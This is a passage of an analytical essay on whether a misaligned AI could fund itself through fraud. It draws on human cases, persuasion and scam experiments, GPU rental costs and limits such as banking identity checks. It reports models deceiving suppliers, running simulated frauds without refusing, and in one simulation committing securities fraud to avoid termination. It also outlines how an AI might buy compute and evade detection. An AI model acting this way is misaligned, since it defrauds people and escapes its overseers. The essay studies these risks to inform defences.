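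Regulators missed these frauds partly because they deferred to Madoff, who had high standing in the industry, and to Wirecard, which was listed in the DAX. Some investigations were also narrow, such as the SEC's inquiries into Madoff, which focused on front-running.

Investigators also relied on documents from the people they were investigating. For auditors, this reliance is part of how their job is defined. Dyck and colleagues quote the head of a large accounting firm describing an audit as an attestation "based on information that the company itself provides".

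The SEC failed to stop Stanford for a different reason. Its examiners concluded four times that he was probably running a Ponzi scheme, but its enforcement lawyers made no serious effort to stop him until late 2005. According to the Office of Justice Programs' summary of the inspector general's report, the lawyers opened an inquiry eight months after one referral, and only after hearing that another federal agency suspected Stanford of money laundering. Senior officials in the SEC's Fort Worth office thought the agency judged them by the number of cases they brought. According to ABA Journal's *IG Says SEC Largely Ignored Likely Allen Stanford Ponzi Scheme*, this culture favoured "quick hit" cases over complicated ones.

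People outside the government often had little to gain from speaking up. Dyck and colleagues found that 50 percent of auditors who exposed a fraud lost the client within about a year, compared with about 15 percent when somebody else exposed the fraud. Among employees who exposed a fraud and gave their names, 82 percent said they had been fired, pushed out or given significantly different duties.

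The missed warnings look clearer in hindsight than they did at the time. The inquiries examined complaints about firms that turned out to be fraudulent, so we don't know how many equally convincing complaints were made about honest firms. This is less of an excuse for the SEC in Madoff's case, because it could easily have checked his trades.

### What has changed since

Some rules now require the kind of independent confirmation that might have exposed Madoff or Wirecard sooner. In 2009 the SEC tightened its rules for investment advisers who control their clients' assets. Many of them must now let an independent accountant verify those assets once a year without warning, and advisers whose own firm holds the assets, as Madoff's did, face extra requirements. In 2023 the American audit regulator adopted a standard requiring auditors to confirm a company's cash with the bank or obtain similarly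 direct evidence.

It is hard to tell how much fraud these rules prevent. Each applies broadly, so there is no obvious comparison group like the companies that Andersen had not audited, and frauds that are deterred leave no record. A confirmation is also only as reliable as the person who gives it. In Wirecard's case, a bank employee vouched for the company's money.

The evidence is better for an earlier change, a new American standard that gave auditors more responsibility for finding fraud in October 2002. Dyck and colleagues found that the share of frauds exposed by auditors then rose from 6 to 24 percent, while the SEC's share rose from 5 to 10 percent. Some of this may have been a reaction to the collapse of Enron, WorldCom and Andersen, which also gave auditors reason to be careful.

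Rewards for whistleblowers also seem to help expose fraud. Someone who reveals a fraud against the US government can receive 15 to 30 percent of the money the government recovers. Claims for these rewards are especially common in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41 percent of the healthcare frauds in the study but only 14 percent of those in other industries. Successful claimants received an average of $46.7 million. By contrast, the researchers found no effect from a 2002 law that protected whistleblowers against retaliation without paying them. In 2010 Congress introduced similar rewards for information about securities fraud.

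ACFE's survey suggests that hotlines and other formal reporting channels also help expose fraud. The median fraud lasted 11 months at organisations with them and 17 months at those without. Organisations with hotlines may be better managed in other ways, which could explain part of the difference.

SEC chairman Mary Schapiro responded to the Stanford report by saying that the agency had already implemented most of the seven recommendations, according to the Jamaica Gleaner (2010). This was the agency's own assessment, and implementing the recommendations does not show that they catch fraudsters.

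Blockchain tracing has been most useful after the money has gone, as in the studies of the scam compounds and FTX. It could not have exposed FTX's shortage by itself, because FTX recorded what it owed customers only in its private database. Since 2022 several exchanges have published evidence of the coins they hold, but this is of little use in judging whether they can repay everyone unless they also prove how much they owe.

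## What AI systems have been measured to do

There is no record of AI frauds to compare with the human cases, and researchers cannot ethically let a system cheat people out of their savings. Instead, they use stand-ins that each test one part of a fraud, such as a donation of up to £1, the installation of a harmless app, or a payment between simulated people. Crime records cover real losses but rarely show how much of the work AI did.

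### Donations to Save the Children

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment that came closest to obtaining real money. The researchers, several of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, compared Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 professional fundraising canvassers. The canvassers came from Appco UK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity Save the Children between 2016 and 2023.

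The participants were people who take online surveys for pay. Each had a text conversation about Save the Children, typically lasting ten minutes, without being told whether they were talking to a human. They then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

| Conversation partner | Participants | Extra donation per person, compared with the control group | 95% confidence interval |
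|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1,528 | 21.3p | 16.6p to 26.0p |
| Canvassers | 1,019 | 6.6p | 1.5p to 11.6p |

The AI's effect on donations was more than three times the canvassers'. That ratio is quite uncertain because the canvassers' effect could plausibly have been between 1.5p and 11.6p. The difference of 14.7p is more certain, with a confidence interval of 11.3p to 18.1p.

This experiment tested persuasion rather than fraud, since the charity is real and the researchers had told the AI to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves. Participants could give at most £1 each, which the researchers provided, whereas Appco's donors had given an average of about £36.50. In total, the AI's conversations raised about £325 more than the same number of neutral chats would have.

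About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another £1, and the earlier conversations with the AI or the canvassers had no detectable effect on how much they donated. This matters little to a fraudster who needs one payment, but someone running a Ponzi scheme has to keep clients confident for years.

In three earlier experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether AI could change people's views on British political issues. The AI models were more persuasive than every group of humans, including debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The models shifted opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than these debaters did.

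The models' advantage seems to come from how much they write. They averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than coached debaters. The platform stopped people from copying and pasting, but real scammers can paste prepared messages, which would probably narrow the gap.

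Accuracy made little difference to persuasion. The total number of factual claims in a conversation, true or false, predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of false claims barely correlated (0.05) with their sense that the other side had lied. This result suggests that people would get little warning from the conversation itself, though they might check more carefully before handing over their savings.

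### A week of text messages

Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) studied relationship investment scams more directly in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*. They imitated the stage in which a scammer builds trust. This stage lasts much longer than a ten-minute appeal for a charity.

Twenty-two people completed the experiment. For seven days, each of them exchanged WhatsApp messages with two strangers and believed that both were human. One was an AI agent that used Claude 3.7 Sonnet for conversation and GPT-4o mainly for summaries and other support. The other was a university recruit with six hours of training in scammers' methods. All the conversations were platonic, and on the last day each stranger asked the participant to install a harmless app.

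The participants trusted the AI more than the human partner overall (p = 0.007) and sent it 70 to 80 percent of their messages. About 46 percent installed the app the AI recommended, compared with 18 percent for the human partner.

Those percentages represent only about ten people and four people. An exact test gives a p-value between 0.03 and 0.18, depending on how many participants installed both apps. (A p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the two partners were equally persuasive.) The result passes the usual threshold of 0.05 only if all four people who installed the human's app also installed the AI's. The partners recommended different apps, a puzzle game and a productivity tool, and some participants may have preferred the productivity tool. The evidence that participants trusted the AI more is therefore stronger than the evidence that they were more likely to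 do what it asked.

The comparison with real scammers is weaker still. The human partners did the task as part of their ordinary jobs, while workers in scam compounds have months of practice and face violence if they miss their targets. The participants had agreed to spend at least 15 minutes a day with each partner, so the experiment cannot show whether an AI could get a stranger to reply. Ten others withdrew before the end, for reasons the researchers say were unrelated to the study. Installing a free app is also a much smaller decision than sending money.

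Some participants briefly suspected that they were talking to an AI, but nearly all of them decided they were not. After the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 picked it out. Gressel and colleagues put this down to hindsight. It could also mean that people can recognise an AI fairly well once prompted to consider the possibility.

The researchers tested automatic moderation tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI on 250 invented scam conversations, and none of the tools identified any of them as a scam. The conversations covered only the early, friendly stages, before anyone asks for money, so each message contained little that a filter could flag.

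Gressel and colleagues also interviewed 145 people who had worked in scam compounds, most of them victims of trafficking. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87 percent of the staff made first contact with scam targets or built their trust. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 on said they used ChatGPT in their daily work, mostly to translate, polish and draft messages.

People still ran the conversations, and senior staff took over when it was time to get the money. The insiders said these managers considered that stage too important to leave to software. They also said cost was the main obstacle to automating the rest, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than the AI.

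### Fraud on a simulated social network

Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Agents Collude Online*, tested fraud from first contact to payment, using simulated victims. They built an artificial social network in which language models controlled all the accounts. Ten fraudsters and 100 ordinary users could post, comment and send private messages. The researchers told the fraudsters to deceive as many users as possible into transferring money, and let them choose their methods.

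The fraudsters started with false posts covering 28 kinds of fraud, including fake investments, jobs, prizes and charities. The researchers measured success by the share of ordinary users who had lost money by the end, and by the share of private conversations between a fraudster and a user that ended in a successful fraud.

| Model playing the fraudsters | Users defrauded | Private conversations ending in fraud |
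|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 60.2% |
| Claude 4.0 Sonnet | 17% | 76.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 17% | 64.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 11% | 45.8% |
| GPT-4o | 4% | 11.1% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4% | 0% |

More capable models generally did better. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded in fewer of its private conversations than Claude 4.0 Sonnet but defrauded far more users, partly because it posted and commented so often that its false offers kept reappearing in people's feeds. Its agents also helped each other, and when the researchers stopped them from sharing information privately, the share of users defrauded fell from 41 to 17 percent. The share of DeepSeek-R1's private conversations that had succeeded rose from about 11 percent after five exchanges to about 60 percent after 40.

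These rates are weak evidence about real people, because they depend heavily on which model plays the victims. In the table, that model is Qwen-2.5-32B, which is fairly small. When DeepSeek-V3 played the fraudsters, it defrauded 11 percent of those victims, 4 percent of victims played by a larger Qwen model, and 1 percent of victims played by DeepSeek-V3 itself. The experiment does not show which of these models, if any, is as gullible as a person. Simulated users also have no savings to lose and no bank that might question the payment.

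The measurements are also rather noisy. In different parts of the study, Ren and colleagues give 11, 12 and 15 percent as DeepSeek-V3's result against 100 users of the same kind. Llama 3.1 405B and several other models defrauded a few users without any successful private conversations, which is hard to reconcile with the researchers' statement that the transfers happen in private.

Adding more users did not necessarily produce more victims. Ten DeepSeek-V3 fraudsters defrauded 12 of 100 users, 15 of 200 and 7 of 500. With 1,000 users, 100 fraudsters defrauded about the same share as ten had with 100 users, though more slowly.

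In the simulation, warning labels reduced the share of users defrauded by DeepSeek-V3 from 15 to 10 percent. An AI monitor that removed suspicious accounts reduced it to 3 percent, and persuading all the users to warn each other reduced it to 2 percent. The last defence would be harder to arrange against a scam compound, whose victims don't know each other.

The clearest finding is that the models playing fraudsters, which were the subject of the test, hardly ever refused to take part. The exception was Llama 3.1 405B, which often chose to do nothing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 0.3 percent of the time. These results show that models will carry out a fraud when told to, at least in a simulation, but not that they would start one unprompted.

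### A year of running a vending machine

A large fraud also requires consistent work over months or years. The nearest test is a business simulation by Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes how an AI agent runs a vending machine for a simulated year. The agent orders stock, sets prices, copes with disruptions and negotiates with suppliers, some of whom try to take advantage of it. TechFeed reports that each agent starts with $500 and handles between 3,000 and 6,000 messages. The score is the money in the agent's bank account at the end, so profit counts however the agent makes it.

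In July 2026 Claude Opus 5 set a record in a vending test, with an average final balance of $11,182 over five runs. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, it invented bids from suppliers, broke agreements with rival agents and ignored complaints from customers who were owed refunds.

TechFeed reports that the record $11,182 came from a version of the test in which the agent has no competitors, and that the misconduct occurred in a separate competitive version, so lying did not produce the record. In the competitive version, several agents run machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay each other. Claude Opus 5 did not win that round despite its false statements. It came second with about $7,000, behind GPT-5.6 Sol with about $7,400 and ahead of Kimi K3 with about $3,200.

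The invented bids are still relevant to fraud, because the agent was trying to gain money by deception when it falsely claimed to have cheaper offers. But this is a common trick in business, and very different from taking deposits with no intention of returning them. The agents in the competitive round also knew that their rivals were AIs, and may have treated them differently as a result.

### Complaints that mention AI

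The FBI first counted AI-related losses in the 2025 edition of its annual report on internet crime (KTVU, *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time*, 2026), so there is no earlier figure to show a trend. Its complaint centre received 22,364 AI-related complaints in 2025, with losses of $893 million, or about 4 percent of all losses reported to it. Investment fraud accounted for $632 million of the AI-related losses.

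| Type of fraud | AI-related complaints | AI-related losses | Average AI-related loss | Average loss in all complaints of this type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 4,356 | $632 million | $145,000 | $119,000 |
| Business email compromise | 135 | $30 million | $224,000 | $123,000 |
| Romance and similar scams | 626 | $19 million | $30,000 | $40,000 |

The higher averages for investment fraud and business email compromise do not show that AI makes a fraud more profitable. Fraudsters may use AI more often against richer victims, and people who lose a lot may look harder for an explanation and so be more likely to notice that AI was used. The average for business email compromise is also based on only 135 complaints, so a few large losses could have raised it.

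The total could be too low, because victims often don't notice that AI was used. It could also be too high, because the FBI counts any complaint that contains "AI-related information", which could include some about false investments in AI. The FBI also argues that many victims must not realize how far AI was involved, because losses from all investment fraud exceeded $8 billion. That doesn't follow, since people could have committed most of those frauds without AI.

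These figures don't distinguish a fraud that software largely carried out from one in which a person used a chatbot to correct their English. The Arup fraud, for example, would count as AI-related even though people did most of the work.

### One man with a chatbot

A case from May 2026 shows the division of labour more clearly, because the fraudster accidentally exposed his files. The security company Trend Micro found them and described his work in *One Man, One AI, One Fake Persona*. He was a Russian speaker who posed as an American military veteran on Telegram, where his channel had about 17,000 subscribers. From September 2025 he used AI, mainly Google's Gemini, for much of the work.

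The man made the important decisions. He invented the persona, chose American conspiracy theorists as his audience, planned the sale of a cryptocurrency token and picked the tools. Gemini wrote posts in the persona's style, set up servers, repaired code and helped guess passwords. The man usually approved the posts before they appeared, but he could also let the software publish them on its own. Once, he slept for about nine hours and woke to find that it had posted every 20 minutes all night, with Russian slang in the English text.

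One man hoped to make money from a pump-and-dump scheme, in which a fraudster talks up the price of an asset and then sells it. He asked Gemini how much one round would earn once his chatbot had 5,000 active users. But the chatbot was not working when Trend Micro examined it, and the token sale ended before it raised a meaningful sum. He did gain control of 29 website administrator accounts, break into at least one company and empty at least one victim's cryptocurrency wallet. Much of this was hacking that involved little deception.

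Trend Micro describes his takings as limited but gives no total. His costs were also close to zero, since he probably used stolen access to Gemini. AI let him do work that might otherwise have needed several people, but he had few paying victims despite posting cheaply to a large audience. The channel had existed for more than four years before he began using AI, so the audience cannot all be attributed to AI.

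### Records, audits and money

Researchers have measured AI conversation and persuasion fairly well, and have begun to measure what happens when many AI agents work at once. There is much less evidence on how well AI performs the tasks that let the largest frauds last.

None of these experiments required an AI to maintain false records that outsiders could check, as Madoff's staff did for at least 17 years. A vending machine agent has to stay coherent over thousands of messages, but only for one simulated year, and no auditor asks the suppliers whether they made the bids it quoted. Experiments on persuasion don't test this ability either, because persuasion helps little when a bank contradicts the records.

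The experiments also provide almost no evidence about whether AI systems could hold large sums. In the donation experiment, the researchers controlled the bonuses and the money went to a charity. The payments on the simulated social network didn't go through a real bank, and the vending machine agents started with an open account. None of the systems had to open an account in its own name or protect millions of dollars from a freeze. Newer models may do better at identity checks than the models the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes, but none of these experiments tested that.

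No AI system ran a large fraud on its own initiative in any of the recorded crimes described here. The man on Telegram, the managers of the scam compounds and the fraudsters who deceived Arup all chose to commit their crimes and used AI to help. Complaint statistics could easily miss a fraud that an AI started, because victims report their losses but seldom know whether a person or an AI was writing to them.

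## What the money would buy an AI

Computing power comes first in Carlsmith's list of what money could buy a misaligned system. Large AI models run on specialised processors, and many companies rent these out by the hour. A year has 8,760 hours, so

processors running for a year = money ÷ (hourly price × 8,760)

At $2.50 an hour, one processor costs $21,900 a year, and $1 billion rents about 45,700 of them.

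### The price of a processor

Nvidia's H100 is an older chip that is still in wide use. The market price of renting one fell from $6.62 an hour in late 2023 to $2.80 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. Prices have risen since then. IntuitionLabs, which compares rental prices on its blog, checked sellers' price lists on 10 October 2026 and found that Runpod and Lambda charged $3.99 an hour for an H100, while Amazon charged $6.88 without advance booking. Another seller, Nebius, raised its price to $4.50 that month, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*.

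A price of $4 an hour is therefore near the low end of what a customer without a long contract would have paid in October 2026. At that price, a processor costs about $35,000 a year. Customers who commit for longer pay less. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* puts the price on a one-year contract at $2.35 an hour in March 2026, up from $1.70 five months earlier.

### How many copies it could run

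The number of copies depends on the model. Kimi K2.6 is an open-weight model, meaning its developer has published the files needed to run it. According to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), it was the most capable open model in May 2026. It consists of a trillion numbers, called weights, which take up 500 gigabytes when compressed. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so one copy needs at least seven. Sellers usually rent H100s in servers of eight, so I assume each copy uses eight processors, which cost about $280,000 a year to rent.

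| Money | Processors for a year at $2.50 | Processors for a year at $4 | Copies of Kimi K2.6 at $4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 46 | 29 | 3 |
| $100 million | 4,600 | 2,900 | 360 |
| $1 billion | 45,700 | 28,500 | 3,600 |
| $5 billion | 228,000 | 143,000 | 17,800 |

One copy of the model can work on many tasks at once. A server of eight H100s has 140 gigabytes of memory left after loading the model. On Epoch AI's figures, a conversation of 8,000 tokens (pieces of text slightly shorter than a word) uses about 0.28 gigabytes, so the server has room for 500 such conversations, or about 31 with 128,000 tokens each. Running that many at once would probably be slow, but three copies could still do the computer work of far more than three people.

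Newer chips would do more work for the same money. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news article, reports Epoch AI's estimate that Nvidia's GB300 can handle eight times as much work by AI agents as the older H200. In a test with the newer model Kimi K3, the GB300 reached only about half of what Epoch AI had predicted. Nebius charges 76 percent more for the closely related B300 than for the H200, so a customer might get between 2 and 4.5 times as much work per dollar from the newer chips.

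A system that needs a model only now and then could pay a provider for each use instead of renting servers. Epoch AI calculates that $300 a day buys about 25 million tokens of output from Kimi K2.6. At that rate, $1 million would last nine years. However, the provider could see what the system was doing and cut it off.

All of this assumes a public model is good enough. A system built on a closed model would first have to obtain its own weights, which its developer has strong reasons to guard and would not sell.

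### What it costs to train a leading model

Published training costs often cover only the final run, which produces the finished model. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg uses Epoch AI's data to July 2026 and puts the most expensive known run in the hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023. The data cover only some models, so other runs may have cost more.

Developers spend much more on experiments, generating training data and models they never release than on final training runs for released models. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, but only about $500 million of that on those final runs. Anthropic reportedly spent $4.1 billion on training in 2025, according to Epoch AI. A few billion dollars is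 therefore a more realistic minimum than a few hundred million for a system trying to train a successor as good as the best existing models, and the cost is rising.

A developer that follows the leaders can spend far less. Over roughly a year, the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai spent $141 million and $216 million on computing for research. Their final training runs cost only about $32 million and $27 million. Denain and Wu suggest that followers can save on experiments by reading published research or by training on the output of leading models. The evidence is mixed. MiniMax put a larger share of its budget into final runs than OpenAI did, as the theory predicts, but Z.ai's share was close to OpenAI's.

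Followers may not be far behind the leading developers. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that in October 2026 Z.ai's best model was six to seven months behind the closed models in cyber capabilities, though Z.ai has probably increased its spending since it published those accounts. A misaligned system might do even better by improving an existing model. It could also buy a share in an AI developer, as FTX did when it invested $500 million in Anthropic.

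### Compared with the industry

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, Tom's Hardware reported after their first-quarter results. In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) had put the expected total for the largest cloud companies at nearly $700 billion. The net loss from Madoff's fraud, $17.3 billion, is about 2.4 percent of the four companies' plan. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the largest cloud companies spent $156.1 billion in the first quarter, which equals Madoff's net loss every ten days.

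Capital spending pays for buildings and equipment that last for years, so it is not directly comparable with a year's rent. AI developers' computing bills are a closer comparison. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. At that rate, Madoff's $17.3 billion would last about five months, and the $4 billion that Bankman-Fried spent freely just over one. Epoch AI also reports that OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026. That is slightly more than the $47 billion total for the seven individual frauds compared earlier, some of which ran for decades.

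For $5 billion, an AI could rent 143,000 H100 processors for a year, or about 1 percent of the world's stock in January 2026. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* puts that stock at more than 15 million H100s or their equivalent. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind alone had the equivalent of between 1 million and 2.5 million H100s at the end of 2025.

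So a misaligned system could not outspend the AI industry with the proceeds of fraud, even if it matched the most successful fraudsters in history. If its plan depended on doing research faster than the leading companies or running more copies than they do, it would need another source of computing power. Its share of the world's computing capacity would also shrink quickly. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the total grew 2.6-fold over the same year. At that rate, a fleet of fixed size that made up 1 percent of the total would make up about 0.4 percent a year later.

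An AI could still do harm with smaller sums. Keeping a copy of itself running costs the same however much Microsoft spends on data centres. Epoch AI expects small, cheap models to match today's best ones before long, which would make modest aims like this cheaper even as competing with the industry gets more expensive. The industry's size matters mainly because companies and governments could use some of their computing power to look for the AI and defend against it.

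### How much each aim needs

The amount a system would need to obtain therefore depends on its aim. The table matches several aims to the money that human fraudsters could spend freely, as far as is known. The hiring cost assumes 100 people at $100,000 a year each.

| Aim | Rough cost | Human frauds that reached it |
|---|---|---|
| Keep three copies of Kimi K2.6 running for a year | $1 million | The typical Ponzi schemer prosecuted by the SEC, in about 16 months |
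| Employ 100 people for a year | $10 million | Fewer than a quarter of those Ponzi schemers |
| Train a model as a follower | $100–200 million | OneCoin, FTX, Stanford and, allegedly, 1MDB and Prince Group |
| Train a leading model | $5 billion or more | FTX and 1MDB came close, over several years |
| Rival a leading AI company for a year | $40–50 billion | None; only the whole scam industry, on the highest estimates |

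Ordinary criminals obtain enough money for the first aim. The median workplace fraud, $104,000, would pay to run one copy for about four and a half months. But rent recurs, so the system would have to keep obtaining money or find a cheaper way to run.

The cost of hiring is harder to estimate because an AI system might need only a few people. One accomplice who can open a bank account or sign a lease could be worth more to it than another hundred processors.

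Rimasauskas's $120 million falls within the range for a follower's model, but I left him out of that row because his victims recovered most of the money. I left Madoff out of the last three rows because he needed nearly all his clients' money to pay withdrawals.

The record of human fraud offers almost no support for scenarios in which an AI obtains more than a few billion dollars by deception. To pay for a rival to OpenAI through fraud, an AI system would have to take about as much in one year as the seven individual frauds took in total, and keep nearly all of it.

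### Obstacles to spending it

The table of processors assumes that someone will rent them out at the listed price, which was often untrue in 2026. SemiAnalysis looked for 64 H100s or H200s that spring and found that half the sellers it asked had none. Customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. Processors were also scarce in China. Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 in the Yangtze River Delta breaks 87,000* reports that in early September a customer there offered 100,000 yuan a month per server for a three-month rental of H100s and found no seller. The going rate was about 82,500 yuan.

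AI companies have reserved much of the supply of processors with four- or five-year contracts. Sellers prefer such customers and often borrow against the contracts, so their lenders also want to know whether the customer can pay. An unknown company with plenty of cash and no history would probably face questions, though it could offer to pay in advance. Advance payments are typically 25 percent, and a fraudster might lose both the money and the processors if the fraud were discovered.

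For small rentals, identity checks are a bigger obstacle than the shortage. Unless models have become better at passing them, an AI might need a human to open even a small account. But checks on buyers can fail on a very large scale. Epoch AI estimates in *Our latest work* that smugglers brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025, despite American export controls. The central estimate, 660,000, is more than four times the number that $5 billion would rent for a year.

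Smuggling is an imperfect comparison because the smugglers had companies, warehouses and people to carry the chips, and they delivered hardware that the seller could no longer switch off. A cloud company can cut off a customer within minutes of learning that the money was stolen, so rented copies are safe only while the fraud stays hidden. Buying the processors would avoid that risk but would require a building, electricity and staff, all of which are easier to trace than an online account.

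Large purchases would attract attention even if every payment cleared. The world's 15 million H100-equivalents use more than 10 gigawatts of power, so a fleet of 143,000 would use at least 95 megawatts. SemiAnalysis describes AI companies as the buyers in contracts of 50 to 100 megawatts or more, and it tracks the large contracts individually, so a new customer of that size would stand out. Splitting the order among many sellers would make each purchase less conspicuous but would require more accounts and identities. It would also work better for running separate copies of an AI, which can be in different places, than for training a large model, which usually needs thousands of processors with fast connections between them.

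## Which limits on human fraudsters would bind an AI

An AI attempting fraud would face most of the obstacles that human fraudsters faced, but it would find some easier to overcome and others harder. The table applies to an AI system of roughly human skill that can run many copies of itself and has no legal identity.

| Limit on human fraudsters | For an AI | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Labour for conversation and paperwork | Looser | Copies of a model can do both cheaply |
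| Consistency of false records | Probably looser | Software can check each entry against all the others |
| Accomplices | Looser | Copies can replace most of the insiders |
| Reputation | Tighter | A good record takes years, though an AI can borrow someone else's name |
| Legal identity and bank accounts | Tighter | Banks deal with people and companies |
| Cash to meet withdrawals | Same | False balances exceed the real cash, whoever invents them |
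| Independent confirmation | Same | A bank's answer does not depend on the fraudster's skill |
| Fear of punishment | Looser, with unclear effects | Nobody can imprison an AI, but its developer can shut it down |

### Labour, records and accomplices

Most of the work in a scam compound is conversation, which language models can already do well. The consultancy BCG forecasts that AI agents able to run a scam from start to finish would cut its cost by 90 percent or more, and that successful scams and frauds could at least double. When BCG wrote, it thought models could not quite do this, but it expected them to be able to run scams lasting days or weeks within one to two years.

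Together, these forecasts suggest that labour is not the only limit. If costs fell by 90 percent, scammers could make ten times as many attempts for the same money. If only twice as many attempts succeeded, the success rate would have dropped by 80 percent. Something else would be limiting the scammers, such as banks' checks or a shortage of people willing to believe them.

Some frauds also require a lot of paperwork, which occupied most of Madoff's accomplices. An AI could do much of this work and check every invented trade against past market prices. The experiments described earlier did not test whether a system could keep such records consistent for years, but doing so seems easier for software than for a team of clerks.

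Consistent records protect a fraud only until someone compares them with the outside world. McCallum, writing about the risks of AI inside companies, imagines an agent recording fake sales orders, which might go unnoticed until an investor's inquiry or a budget review forced someone to check. McCallum compares such an agent to Nick Leeson, a trader who hid his losses at Barings Bank for three years. An earthquake in Kobe then moved the markets against him, and even better bookkeeping could not have kept his £800 million of losses hidden.

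An AI could also use copies of itself as accomplices. Several human accomplices testified partly to reduce their prison sentences, and copies would not have that motive. But those people mostly talked after the frauds had collapsed, so replacing them removes less risk than one might expect. AI accomplices may not stay silent either. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026) argues that AI agents should be able to report wrongdoing to protect the public, even when this breaks a duty of secrecy. This is a design proposal and doesn't show how present systems would behave.

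### Reputation, identity and bank accounts

Extra computing power cannot give a new firm a long track record like the one Madoff built over decades. Bankman-Fried won investors' trust in less than three years, but he was a real person running a working exchange. An AI would also need a working business, and a person to be its public face.

Impersonating a trusted person is much faster than building a reputation, and AI has made it easier to imitate faces and voices. But the impersonation works only until the target contacts the real person. Fortune (2026) describes a video call to Abrams of Bridge, a company that the payments firm Stripe had acquired. The caller looked and sounded exactly like Stripe's finance chief and asked for an urgent transaction. Abrams discovered the deception when he wrote to the finance chief for more details and got a reply. Impersonation is therefore better suited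 to obtaining a quick payment than to holding people's savings for years.

A bank account would be harder for an AI to obtain. Software without a legal entity behind it cannot use ordinary financial services (*The Agent Economy*, 2026), and even a shell company or trust depends on human directors or beneficiaries. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) lists what a traditional institution requires before it deals with a software agent, including identity checks, money-laundering checks and an agreement about who is liable. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the security of AI agents that make payments, adds that identity rules assume a human account holder and that no jurisdiction licenses AI agents as financial institutions.

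New rules could tighten this limit. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes that AI agents taking economically significant actions should have to register and show credentials, which businesses would check much as banks check their customers. Because people acting for themselves would face no new checks, the rule would depend on businesses being able to tell when they are dealing with an AI.

### Cash, confirmation and punishment

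A Ponzi scheme run by an AI would owe its clients more than it had, just as Madoff's did. An AI might predict withdrawals more accurately and could speak to every worried client at once. This would help against rumours, but many investors withdrew money in 2008 because they needed cash, and reassurance would not have changed that. Scam compounds avoid the problem by abandoning each victim. An AI could do the same, but it would then have to keep finding new victims.

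Independent confirmation works as well against an AI as against a person, provided that someone does it. The Philippine banks that supposedly held Wirecard's money would have denied having it, however good the company's documents were. Better imitation makes it more important, though, to reach the third party through contact details that the suspect did not supply. An AI would also benefit from the reluctance to check that protected Madoff for so long.

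Fear of punishment is the least certain limit because it is unclear how much it restrains people. Eugene Soltes, a Harvard Business School professor, spent seven years speaking and writing to nearly 50 prominent executives convicted of financial crimes, including Madoff and Stanford. According to ProMarket, he concluded that white-collar crime is a failure of intuition rather than reasoning. If so, many of these people never properly weighed the risk of prison, and an AI with no fear of prison may differ from them less than it seems. However, Soltes spoke only to people whom the threat of prison had failed to deter, and it may have stopped many others.

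The legal punishments that human fraudsters face have no direct equivalent for software. *AI Identity* (2026) finds that no jurisdiction has a liability framework for autonomous AI agents, and that the European Union's AI Act does not assign responsibility when an agent exceeds its instructions. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) notes that agents lack legal personhood and that a company's human founder may be hard to hold liable for what the agents do. A developer can still shut a system down, but threatening to do so could backfire. In a simulation described in *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* (2026), an agent committed securities fraud rather than accept termination.

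### Working through people and companies

An AI could get round its lack of an identity by working through a willing human partner, who could open accounts, sign contracts and appear in public. But the partner could also confess, demand a larger share or keep all the money, and the AI could hardly take them to court. The partner would also fear prison, even if the AI did not. Relying on a person would therefore bring back most of the risks that the AI avoided by using copies of itself as accomplices.

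A deceived partner can't confess to a fraud they don't know about, but they also have no reason to hide anything from a bank or the police. In the Missouri case described earlier, the fraudsters lost their largest payment because they used a deceived person's account twice. An AI that relied on deceived account holders would probably have to replace them often.

A company that deploys an AI agent gives it even more than a partner does. McCallum's imaginary agent has the company's name, its customers' trust and some access to its systems, much of which an outside AI would have to build for itself. This may be the most plausible way for an AI acting on its own to commit a large fraud. It could also be the easiest to guard against, because the company decides what the agent may do.

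McCallum suggests borrowing controls from trading firms, which separate duties so that traders cannot record false trades themselves. They also make traders take holidays, because a fraud may surface when the person maintaining it is away. A company could replace an AI agent from time to time, require human approval above a certain number of orders, and have people check its work.

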